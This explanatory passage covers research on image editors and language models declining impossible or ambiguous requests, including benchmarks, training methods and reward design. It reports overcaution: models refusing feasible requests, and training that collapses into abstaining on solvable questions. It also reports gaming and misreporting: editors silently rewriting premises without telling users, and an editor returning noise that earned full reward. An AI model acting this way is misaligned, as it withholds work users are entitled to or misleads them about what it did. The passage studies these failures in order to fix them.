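Besides the false refusal rate, a model can be judged by its editing success, the share of feasible requests for which it returns a valid picture, and its refusal success, the share of infeasible requests that it declines. A model that always draws or always declines scores zero on one of these two measures.

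Because some models' interfaces always return an image, the results below count a written refusal even if an image follows it.

### Nearly identical pairs

Draw-or-Decline consists of 1,050 pairs of similar requests, and only one request in each pair can be done. The requests are similar because a model could otherwise learn to refuse without checking the picture. Each of seven categories has 150 pairs: changes of material, interactions with a medium such as water, motion, pose, spatial arrangement, change over time, and mazes.

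In the first six categories, both requests use the same image with different instructions. One infeasible instruction is to add a coating to the rear spoiler of a car that has no spoiler. The editor would have to add a spoiler first, which would break the rule that the rest of the image stays the same.

In the maze category, both requests give the same instruction, to draw a red path from start to end without crossing a wall, but they use different images. A program generates a maze with exactly one path, then creates the second maze by turning one cell of that path, at least four moves from either end, into a wall. A search algorithm confirms that the first maze has a solution and the second has none.

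For the other labels, two AI models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the openly available Kimi-K3, each wrote two infeasible instructions for each of 900 images. Shi and colleagues kept an instruction only if both models agreed that no valid edit existed. Three people then reviewed the final selection and replaced four instructions. A missing colour did not by itself make a request infeasible, because an editor can repaint things, but an instruction to edit "the red tablet" has no target if none of the tablets is red. The researchers also excluded any request that was possible under a reasonable reading, so an ambiguous instruction could not count as infeasible.

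### Editing skill does not bring refusal

The researchers ran eight openly available unified models on all 2,100 requests. They then repeated the test with a reminder added to every request, feasible or not. The reminder told the model that if no solution existed, it should say so and briefly explain why.

| Model | Editing success | Refusal success | Editing, with reminder | Refusal, with reminder | False refusals, with reminder |
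|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0% | 0.5% | 63.9% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| UniReason | 52.8% | 0.1% | 51.9% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| BAGEL | 36.8% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-U | 32.0% | 0.2% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 17.6% |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkMorph | 8.0% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 57.5% | 35.6% |

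Without the reminder, the best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, refused only 4 of the 1,050 infeasible requests. It solved about half of the open mazes and refused none of the blocked ones. ThinkMorph refused most often and was also the worst editor.

The reminder made every model refuse more, but most of them did not refuse selectively. BAGEL refused 55.0% of infeasible requests and 28.9% of feasible ones. This gap of 26 points was the largest among the eight models; a model that refused at random would have a gap of zero. BAGEL-Canvas refused feasible requests more often than infeasible ones. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason made few false refusals, but they refused very few requests of either kind. Half of the requests in this test are infeasible. If infeasible requests are much rarer in ordinary use, most of BAGEL's refusals would be wrong.

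None of the eight is a leading commercial editor, so the *Draw-or-Decline* results do not show how OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 or Google's Nano Banana Pro would perform. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) includes both in its comparison.

### Four ways to handle a missing pond

The models write out their reasoning before they draw. For five of the models, two annotators read the reasoning for every infeasible request in the runs without the reminder and sorted the responses into four patterns.

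| Pattern | How the reasoning handles the third pond | Share for UniREdit-BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Concludes that there is no third pond, so the edit is impossible | 0.3% |
| Acknowledge then comply | Mentions that the third pond is missing, then plans to add it | 2.9% |
| Premise rewriting | Plans to dry the only pond, without mentioning the change | 21.3% |
| Premise acceptance | Plans the edit as if there were three ponds | 75.5% |

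All five models rewrote or accepted the premise in at least 96.8% of their responses. In more than half of their responses, BAGEL and Uni-CoT did not check the image at all. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason described the image, but about half of their responses included things that were not there. SenseNova-U1.0 mostly rewrote the premise. In 48.1% of its responses, it dropped the part of the instruction that did not fit and edited an object that was in the image.

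Premise rewriting may sometimes give users what they want, since a user who miscounted the ponds would be happy to see the only one dry. The fault is that the model does not mention the substitution. Returning the picture with a note such as "There is only one pond, so I dried that one" might serve this user better than a refusal, but it would not count as abstention under the strict definition, because the model still produces a picture.

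*CAMILA*, an earlier editing method by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), applies only the instructions that fit the image and ignores the rest. The researchers observe that most editors try to follow every instruction, even contradictory ones. CAMILA's approach suits a request to brighten the sky and dry out the third pond, where only the sky can be changed. But the user still gets a picture and needs some other way to learn that the system skipped the pond.

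### A separate reader and drawer

Many products use a vision-language model to read the request and an image model to draw. Shi and colleagues built four such pipelines. In each, a Qwen vision-language model processed the image, reasoned in text and wrote a new instruction, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 drew from that instruction alone.

Three of the four readers recognised impossible requests far more often than the unified models did. Without a reminder, Qwen3-VL-8B called 53.9% of the infeasible requests impossible, and only 1.0% of the feasible ones. The pipeline drew a picture anyway, because the reader had no way to stop it. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given the reminder and allowed to stop the pipeline, it refused 84.0% of infeasible requests but also 57.8% of feasible ones, and editing success fell from 61.0% to 20.7%. The largest reader, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, refused 83.6% of infeasible requests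 and 27.8% of feasible ones.

These figures suggest a simple improvement that the study did not test. A developer could leave out the reminder, check the reader's text for a statement that the edit is impossible, and cancel the drawing if there is one. With Qwen3-VL-8B, that would stop about half of the impossible requests and wrongly cancel about 1% of the possible ones. The researchers did not train any of the readers for this task, so the results do not show that a pipeline has to do worse than a single model.

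### How VisTA works

VisTA teaches by example. The researchers prepared 38,224 pairs, 5,200 of them mazes, in four steps:

1. They take a feasible edit with its image, instruction, written reasoning and finished picture. For the six categories of scenes, these come from an existing training collection.
2. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3 each write an infeasible instruction for the same image, and both check the results. For mazes, a program blocks the path.
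3. Kimi-K3 writes an explanation of why the request is impossible. For the scenes, both models check it against the image.
4. The explanation becomes the model's target response. It ends with a marker, the word ABSTAIN in square brackets, and has no picture.

The marker is ordinary text, so whether the model draws depends on what it writes after its reasoning. If it writes the marker, the response ends. Otherwise, it draws.

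Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = (1/N_text) Σ ℓ_text(rᵢ | xᵢ, uᵢ) + λ (1/N_image) Σ Fᵢ ℓ_image(yᵢ | xᵢ, uᵢ, rᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the image, uᵢ the instruction, rᵢ the target text and yᵢ the target picture. The first part is small when the model gives each word of the target text, including the marker, a high probability. The second part is small when the model, starting from noise, moves towards the target picture. Fᵢ is 1 for a feasible request and 0 for an infeasible one, so refusal examples train only the model's text output. The weight λ is 1.

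Each batch holds eight responses in four pairs, and four of the responses are refusals with no picture. If every response has 200 pieces of text and every picture has 1,000 pieces, the text part averages over 8 × 200 = 1,600 pieces and the image part over 4 × 1,000 = 4,000. The image average leaves out the refusals, so they do not dilute what the model learns about drawing.

The researchers started from UniREdit-BAGEL and trained it for 16,384 steps, which took about 7.3 hours on eight graphics processors. Only half of the training examples included the reminder, so that the model would also refuse without it.

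### What the training changed

The table shows results without a reminder for the resulting model, VisTA-BAGEL, and two variants that the researchers trained for comparison.

| Model | Editing success | Refusal success |
|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL (starting point) | 68.4% | 0.4% |
| Trained on feasible examples only | 72.0% | 0.3% |
| Trained with generic refusals | 66.3% | 80.1% |
| VisTA-BAGEL | 74.3% | 93.0% |

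VisTA-BAGEL falsely refused only 0.8% of feasible requests, about 8 out of 1,050. It also gave the correct reason in 91.8% of its responses to infeasible requests.

The higher editing success does not show that learning to refuse made the model draw better. Training on the feasible examples alone raised success to 72.0%, and the model that also learned to refuse succeeded on only 24 more requests. Shi and colleagues trained each model once, and their automatic judge disagreed with the human majority on 3% of sampled edits, so they conclude only that learning to refuse did not make editing worse. Almost all of the gain over UniREdit-BAGEL came from mazes, where success rose from 51.3% to 88.0%. In the other six categories, it rose from about 71% to 72%.

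In the variant with generic refusals, the researchers replaced each explanation with one of 1,000 stock statements that mentioned neither the image nor the instruction. Refusal success fell from 96.0% to 41.3% on mazes, but it fell only from 92.4% to 86.6% in the other categories. They conclude that explanations matter most when a model has to work out from the input whether a request is possible.

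Another possible reason is that the wording reveals that some instructions are infeasible. Outside the mazes, the two instructions in a pair differ, and several of the published infeasible ones contain phrases such as "the second wine glass from the right". If such phrases are more common in infeasible instructions, a model could learn to refuse instructions that contain them without counting anything. Mazes offer no such clue, so VisTA-BAGEL must have used the image to refuse 96.0% of the blocked ones and solve 88.0% of the open ones. The other categories could be tested by giving the model a photograph with three ponds and the same instruction to dry the third, which it would carry out if it had learned to count.

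The model also refused impossible requests in categories it had not trained on. A version trained without mazes refused 94.0% of blocked mazes, and one trained without motion requests refused 90.7% of infeasible motion requests. The maze result is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how often that version refused open mazes. It solved 48.0% of them, so it could have refused up to 52%.

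### Doubt in models that answer in text

Work on models that answer questions about images helps explain why a reminder does so little good. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA 1.6, an older open model with seven billion parameters, multiple-choice questions that included the option "Unanswerable". Prompting it not to guess raised its accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8%, but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%. The same prompt barely affected Qwen3.5-2B.

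One method changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into thousands of separate features, to find the three features most active when the model correctly abstains and the three most active when it correctly answers. The method strengthens the abstention features and weakens the answering features while the model reads the question. The change is larger if the abstention features are already active.

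This raised accuracy on unanswerable questions to 50.3% and lowered it on answerable ones to 31.5%. The balance was better than with the prompt, but the gain was modest. On a second benchmark, with paired questions, the prompt alone did better than the method alone on two of three kinds of problem. The method did better on the third, questions that did not match the image, which most resemble a request for a missing pond.

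Prompting does not always cause needless refusals. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics problems. In one of each pair the model can work out the answer, and in the other it cannot, for example because a wall hides the outcome or the video ends too early. Their score is

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstentions − false abstentions)

where all three terms are rates. A model that always answers scores zero, as does one that always abstains. Without any mention of abstention, the best of 16 models scored 0.292. When the prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from abstaining on 30% of the unanswerable problems to 83%. Its false abstentions rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. For the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B, they rose from 2.8% to 25.6%.

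The strong response to prompting suggests that some models already have the information they need to decline. Pramono and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B to separate answerable from unanswerable problems, then tested them on a different set of problems. The best of the twelve combinations reached an AUROC of 0.91, and the weakest only 0.57. The signal was about as strong when the researchers limited the unanswerable problems to those the model had answered confidently.

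They then added this signal to the model's activity during answerable problems, to see whether it would make the model abstain. Abstentions rose only from 0% to 1% under the ordinary prompt, but from 11% to 54% under the prompt that allowed "I don't know". So in this model the signal could cause abstention, but the ordinary prompt blocked it. In two other open models, the ordinary prompt blocked it less or not at all.

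Unified image models may have a similar unused signal. Their written reasoning rarely mentions a conflict, but Shi and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity. A few hours of training were enough to produce refusals even in new categories, as one would expect if VisTA mainly connected an existing signal to the decision to stop. The training could equally have taught the model to check the image. Applying classifiers like those in *TRAPSBench* to UniREdit-BAGEL before this training would help distinguish these explanations.

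### From impossible requests to underdetermined ones

If a photograph shows three ponds and the user writes "dry out the pond", drying any one of them satisfies the instruction, so the request is feasible by the definition in Draw-or-Decline. VisTA would therefore train the model to pick a pond and draw. Similarly, many pictures could fit a request for "my dog", so the training would not teach the model to decline it. The image and the instruction are enough to label a request infeasible, but the right response to an underdetermined request also depends on what the user wants.

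Evidence from models that answer in text also suggests that caution about one kind of problem does not automatically extend to another. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions with different hidden flaws. A system prompt calling for caution helped OpenAI's o3 detect more impossible goals (up 21 points) and missing objects (up 23), but its detection of ambiguous references fell by 1 point. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The ambiguous set had only 82 items, and both models are now old. In *TRAPSBench*, the internal signal for hidden evidence was much more effective at inducing abstention on other kinds of problem than the signal for videos that ended too early.

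In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested models on ambiguous questions about pictures, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. They combined a prompt with a change to the model's internal activity, which led three models to ask for clarification or list several answers for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones. When a classifier first judged whether the question was ambiguous, these rates fell to 73.6% and 17.0%.

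Detecting ambiguity was the main difficulty in the half of the test that called for a clarifying question. The classifier was right 77.2% of the time there, and the models responded appropriately to 73% to 75% of questions. That share rose to between 87% and 96% when the researchers supplied the correct labels in place of the classifier's. Riedler and colleagues also found that a fair number of questions labelled as ambiguous were not.

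A simple training pair for an image editor would use the instruction "dry out the pond" with a photograph of one pond and again with a photograph of three, where the instruction is ambiguous. For ambiguous instructions, Yan and colleagues selected photographs with two to four objects of the same kind, none more than twice as large as the others, so that no object was the obvious choice. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) describes another method, which takes a clear question and makes it ambiguous. For example, deleting "on the left" from "dry out the pond on the left" would make the request ambiguous, and a simulated user could use the deleted words to answer the model's clarifying question.

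However, as with the breakfast table, the user may not care which of the fitting edits the model chooses. A better pair would keep the photograph and the instruction the same and change the stated purpose:

| Photograph and instruction | Stated purpose | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Three ponds, "dry out the pond" | "It's for a poster about drought." | Dry any one of them |
| Three ponds, "dry out the pond" | "I want to show my neighbour how hers would look." | Ask which pond is hers |

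VisTA's format could support questions by adding a second marker that ends the response after one. The loss would stay the same, with Fᵢ set to 0 for questions as well as refusals. In a third version of the request, the user could ask for a picture of how low the water really was last August, for an insurance claim. If neither the user nor the model knows the level, the model should decline or label the picture as a guess.

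The training set would also need requests that only look unclear, or the model might learn to ask whenever a request mentions a neighbour. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) includes such cases, for example clear instructions that refer to "the chair" in a room with several chairs. In the pond example, the user could add that the neighbour's pond is the one with the jetty, and the model should then draw.

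Most real requests state no purpose, so they have no single correct label. Suppose a picture scores 10 points if it dries out an acceptable pond and 0 if it dries out the wrong one. If 30% of the people who type "dry out the pond" have a particular one of the three ponds in mind, choosing a pond at random scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10/3 = 8 points on average. Asking first scores 10 minus a penalty for the interruption, so the model should ask only if that penalty is below 2. If 90% have a particular pond in mind, choosing at random scores 4 points on average, and asking is better if the penalty is below 6. Developers would have to learn these percentages from users, because the photograph can't show how often people care which pond is dried out.

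## Rewarding abstention without making the product less useful

Suppose a restoration program enlarges a photograph of a blurred house number. It estimates a 60% chance that the last digit is an 8 and a 40% chance that it is a 3. Whether training teaches it to draw the 8 or leave the digit blurred depends on how much a wrong digit costs. Let a right output earn 1 point, a wrong one lose c points, and abstaining earn 0. If the program is right with probability p, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so guessing pays only when

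p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and drawing the 8 earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%, and drawing the 8 loses 0.6 points on average. With c = 0, the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than leaving the digit blurred.

A developer who prefers to avoid negative scores can give 0 for an error and c/(1 + c) for abstaining, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

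### Why tests teach language models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models set c to zero. These tests count only right answers, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, and abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

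Pretraining on text produces some of these errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, but developers choose and tune models using scores that penalize abstention.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, includes an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

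Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tested this on four leading models from 2025, together with a simple safeguard in which the model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would have left it out. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and Kalai and colleagues note that the models would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

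A scoring rule can reward guessing without being the reason models guess, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *AbstentionBench* that it is a cause. They tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the question states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Making a model larger had almost no effect on how often it abstained. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which usually rewards right final answers, reduced abstention by 24% on average. In one family of models with a public checkpoint after each training stage, the stage that rewarded verifiably right answers also reduced abstention.

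The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then made up the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that such models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. All the models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores do not describe current models.

Another objection, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. For example, someone may ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an accurate answer about mobiles. Kalai and colleagues' definition of an error does not cover this, because nothing in the question shows that the person meant landlines. A well-drawn picture of the wrong dog is the same kind of failure. The researchers' scheme also has no separate score for asking a clarifying question, which is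 often the best response to a request for a picture of "my dog".

### What happens when the penalty enters training

The threshold rule assumes that the chance of success is already known. During training, a model has to estimate that chance from its own attempts, and it may start abstaining before it has made enough of them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens.

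Suppose a model answers a question with probability a. Training pushes the choice between answering and abstaining with a strength proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% and about 0.01 when a is 1%. If answers lose points on average, training lowers a, even for questions the model can answer, because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. Once a is close to zero, the model rarely tries those questions, and the push to resume answering them is too weak to matter. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the penalty's effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so training appears to be making progress.

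In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took no more than ten training steps for the reward to make the model abstain on questions it could still solve. The mathematical proof covers simplified models, and its extension to whole written responses does not include an ordinary transformer.

An image editor could easily meet the condition for this collapse. UniREdit-BAGEL, the best editor that Shi and colleagues tested before their own training, succeeded on 68.4% of feasible requests. With c = 1, drawing every feasible request would earn 0.684 − 0.316 = 0.37 points on average. With c = 9, it would lose 2.16 points on average, so the editor could most easily improve its score by not drawing.

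Some training methods also change the penalty without the developer noticing. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and adjusts each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If three of four responses abstain and earn 0, the fourth has an adjusted score of +1.73 if it is right and earns 1, or −1.73 if it is wrong and loses 4.5. Because these scores are the same size, the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%, although a penalty of 4.5 should put the threshold at 82%.

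*KARL* (2026) reports a related "abstention trap" early in training. Many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining looks like the best available choice and the model stops improving its answers.

A penalty can also be the wrong size. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for easy and hard questions alike. Changing the reward for abstaining to r moves the threshold to (1 + r)/2. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tests abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

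Training a model to abstain can make it less useful, even when the training succeeds. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers questions about images, to admit when it did not know a fact. Their paper, *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, compares fine-tuning on example responses with ORPO, which also trains on pairs of better and worse responses. These pairs rank a right answer above a refusal when the model knows the fact, and a refusal above a wrong answer when it does not.

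| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Right answers | Right refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% |

Fine-tuning has the highest sum, but the model lost a quarter of its correct answers. ORPO kept them but produced fewer than half as many correct refusals as fine-tuning did. The sum gives correct answers and correct refusals equal weight, which few people who wanted an answer would accept. If a correct refusal is worth less than about 62% of a correct answer, ORPO scores higher on these two columns.

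### A missing picture has no score

For text, a developer can include "I don't know" in the scoring rule, but image reward models, which supply the score in reinforcement learning for image generators, take a request and an image as input. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tests such models on 2,251 pairs, each with an editing instruction and two edited images. The criteria are whether the edit follows the instruction, whether everything else stays the same, and how good the result looks. A written explanation with no image does not fit this format.

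If a developer scores pictures from 0 to 10 and records a missing picture as 0, even the worst picture scores at least as well as a refusal. This recreates the case of c = 0, and an editor trained on these scores is never rewarded more for declining than for producing a picture.

The data behind these scores leave out requests that call for a refusal. For ordinary edits in *Edit-Compass*, experts chose instructions partly for their feasibility. For edits that involve motion, world knowledge or several images, every expert had to approve the request as feasible and valid. *Edit-Compass* also uses a program to discard shortest-path puzzles with no route from start to end, whereas Shi and colleagues deliberately blocked mazes to create such examples. When the *Edit-Compass* experts compared edited images, they also removed ambiguous cases that they could not settle by discussion.

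Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, filter their training data in a similar way. A vision-language model checks whether each instruction is complete and possible, and whether the object it names is in the photograph. If an instruction fails, the model tries to correct it for up to five rounds. If it still fails, the program tries to generate a replacement, and it discards anything that never passes. "Dry out the third pond" would fail because the photograph has only one, and the correction might be "dry out the pond". Shi and colleagues found the same premise rewriting in the reasoning of image editors, but here it happens before training begins. A vague instruction such as "move the cup over" also fails, because the reward model could not check whether the cup ended up in the right place.

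These filters make sense, because a benchmark or reward only works for requests whose results can be judged. But an editing model trained only on requests that pass them gets no examples of requests it should question or decline.

The study by Chen and colleagues also shows that an editor rewarded only for caution can stop following instructions. Their full reward subtracts a point for each requested change that is missing and a point for each change nobody requested. When they trained an editor on the second penalty alone, it was returning noise by about step 170. The reward model listed no unrequested changes in the noise, so the editor got full marks. With both penalties, average quality rose from 5.21 to 5.88 out of 10.

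Even the two-part reward has no term for refusals. An editor that returned the photograph untouched would lose only one point, for the missing edit. In the third-pond example, that is better than losing two points for inventing two ponds, but the user would not learn why nothing had changed.

Shi and colleagues avoid needing a score for abstention by training through imitation, and Pranav M R and colleagues avoid it by scoring only written descriptions, not refusals to write them.

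A single reward could cover both pictures and refusals if requests were labeled as feasible or infeasible. A valid picture would earn 1 point, an invalid one would lose c, and a refusal would earn 1 point for an infeasible request and 0 for a feasible one. The refusal should have to name the obstacle to earn the point, because otherwise the model could use one stock phrase everywhere. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a text model this way, requiring it to ask a useful question or identify the missing information after declining. For pictures, the paired requests in Draw-or-Decline already supply the feasibility labels.

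### How often a refusal would be right

The number of useful refusals depends on how common infeasible requests are. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 10,000 requests are infeasible, which gives 100 infeasible requests and 9,900 feasible ones.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are infeasible. VisTA-BAGEL, which refused 93.0% of infeasible requests and 0.8% of feasible ones, would correctly refuse 93 requests and wrongly refuse about 79. BAGEL with a reminder that it could decline refused 55.0% of infeasible requests and 28.9% of feasible ones, so it would correctly refuse 55 and wrongly refuse about 2,861. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of infeasible requests.

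| Infeasible requests | VisTA-BAGEL, right refusals | VisTA-BAGEL, wrong refusals | BAGEL, right refusals | BAGEL, wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 80 | 6 | 2,887 |
| 1% | 93 | 79 | 55 | 2,861 |
| 10% | 930 | 72 | 550 | 2,601 |

If a wrong refusal does as much harm as a correct one does good, VisTA-BAGEL's refusals do more good than harm once infeasible requests exceed about 0.9% of the total. For BAGEL, the threshold is about 34%.

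The estimate of 79 wrong refusals is also rough, because it rests on only about eight false refusals in the test by Shi and colleagues. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be between roughly 0.3% and 1.5%, or about 30 to 150 wrong refusals. The rate in a real product might be lower, because an ordinary request to brighten the sky should be harder to mistake for an impossible one than the closely paired requests in that test.

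The share of infeasible requests matters during training too. With c = 1 in the reward for pictures and refusals, and an editor that succeeds on 68.4% of feasible requests, refusing everything earns 0.5 points on average if half of the training requests are infeasible, while drawing everything loses 0.32. If 1% are infeasible, refusing everything earns 0.01 and drawing everything earns 0.35. A balanced training set gives the model enough refusals to learn from, but refusing also earns a far higher average reward in training than it would in use.

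A developer can correct for this after training. Suppose a model trained on a balanced set gives a request a 90% chance of being infeasible, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real requests are infeasible, the correction lowers the odds to 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. A model that declines requests with at least a 50% chance of being infeasible would refuse this one before the correction and draw it afterwards.

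### Choosing a reward that is hard to exploit

The simplest way to protect usefulness is to raise the penalty only when a mistake would matter. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If a model is asked to draw the face behind a mask, the penalty for a wrong face could be 0 when a novelist wants an illustration and 19 when an investigator wants evidence. The confidence thresholds would be 0% and 95%, so the model would draw the face for the novelist and almost always decline for the investigator.

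If the model decides which purpose applies, it can avoid the penalty by treating every request as an illustration. The training program should therefore take the purpose from a label that the model cannot change. Evaluators can then submit the same photograph once with each purpose and check that the response differs. An investigator could still pose as a novelist, so the product should also mark the face as invented.

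When the user knows the missing fact, the developer can penalize the model for each question it asks, as Berant and colleagues do with text assistants. The penalty should apply to every detail requested, or the model could reduce it by putting several questions in one message. A penalty based on how long people take to reply would better reflect the burden on them, but the developer would have to measure it with real people, because simulated users don't get tired.

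**A quick draft with its assumptions listed** lets the user see a result without answering questions first. The generator could deliver the breakfast scene with a note that the table is oak and the light is from early morning, and the furniture seller could then correct the type of wood. The reward has to encourage a short list of only the doubtful choices. Otherwise the model could list everything in the picture, and the seller might overlook the note about the table.

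One solution is to give 1 point for each listed assumption that the user corrects and subtract 0.2 for each one that the user leaves alone. As with guessing, listing a detail raises the expected score only if the chance of a correction exceeds 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. But this creates a worse loophole, because the model could draw a glass table that it expects the seller to reject, list it, and collect the point. Subtracting 2 points for every detail that needs correcting closes the loophole. The model then loses 1 point for a wrong detail if it listed it and 2 if it did not, and at most 0.2 for a right detail.

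A draft is a poor choice for evidence, because someone can pass on the picture without the list.

The last design lets the user set how sure the system must be before it shows a result. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), using factual questions and the language model Qwen3-14B. At a requested threshold of 85%, a right answer earned 0.15 points, a wrong one lost 0.85, and abstaining earned 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 85%. They used reinforcement learning to train some versions to follow the threshold, but none of the changes they compared brought consistent gains.

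A separate selector worked better than the original model's own calibrated confidence. The original model wrote an answer, and a second model, trained to judge such answers, estimated the chance that it was right. The system showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the user's threshold. On TriviaQA, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

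A product might instead ask the generator to state its own confidence. If the reward counts only right outputs, the generator can always report 100% confidence without losing reward, and the user's setting then has no effect. Che and colleagues propose that the model always give an answer and a confidence q during training, and that the system apply the threshold only in use. The model's reward for its confidence is 1 minus the Brier score, the same penalty that trains C3's probe to be calibrated. This reward equals 1 − (Y − q)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

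On its own, this score would also give full marks to a generator that deliberately drew something wrong and reported 0% confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a bonus, Y, for being right. A generator that is right with probability p and reports it honestly then earns 1 + p² on average, while one that fails on purpose earns only 1. Improving the chance of a correct drawing therefore always raises the expected score, and because the model always answers in training, it cannot learn to refuse everything.

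A selector calibrated on one kind of request may still fail on another. Terven and colleagues calibrated theirs on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a second set of questions, where it scored lower on average than a system that always abstained. Developers of an image product would need to check its calibration separately for restored faces, distant text and ordinary edits.

Rewarding abstention would also require knowing which outputs were right. For restoration, developers can blur sharp photographs and compare the outputs with the originals. If a user asks for a picture of "my dog", the user can say whether the result looks like the dog. If a user asks to see the face under a mask, their approval would be a misleading label, because they have never seen the face.
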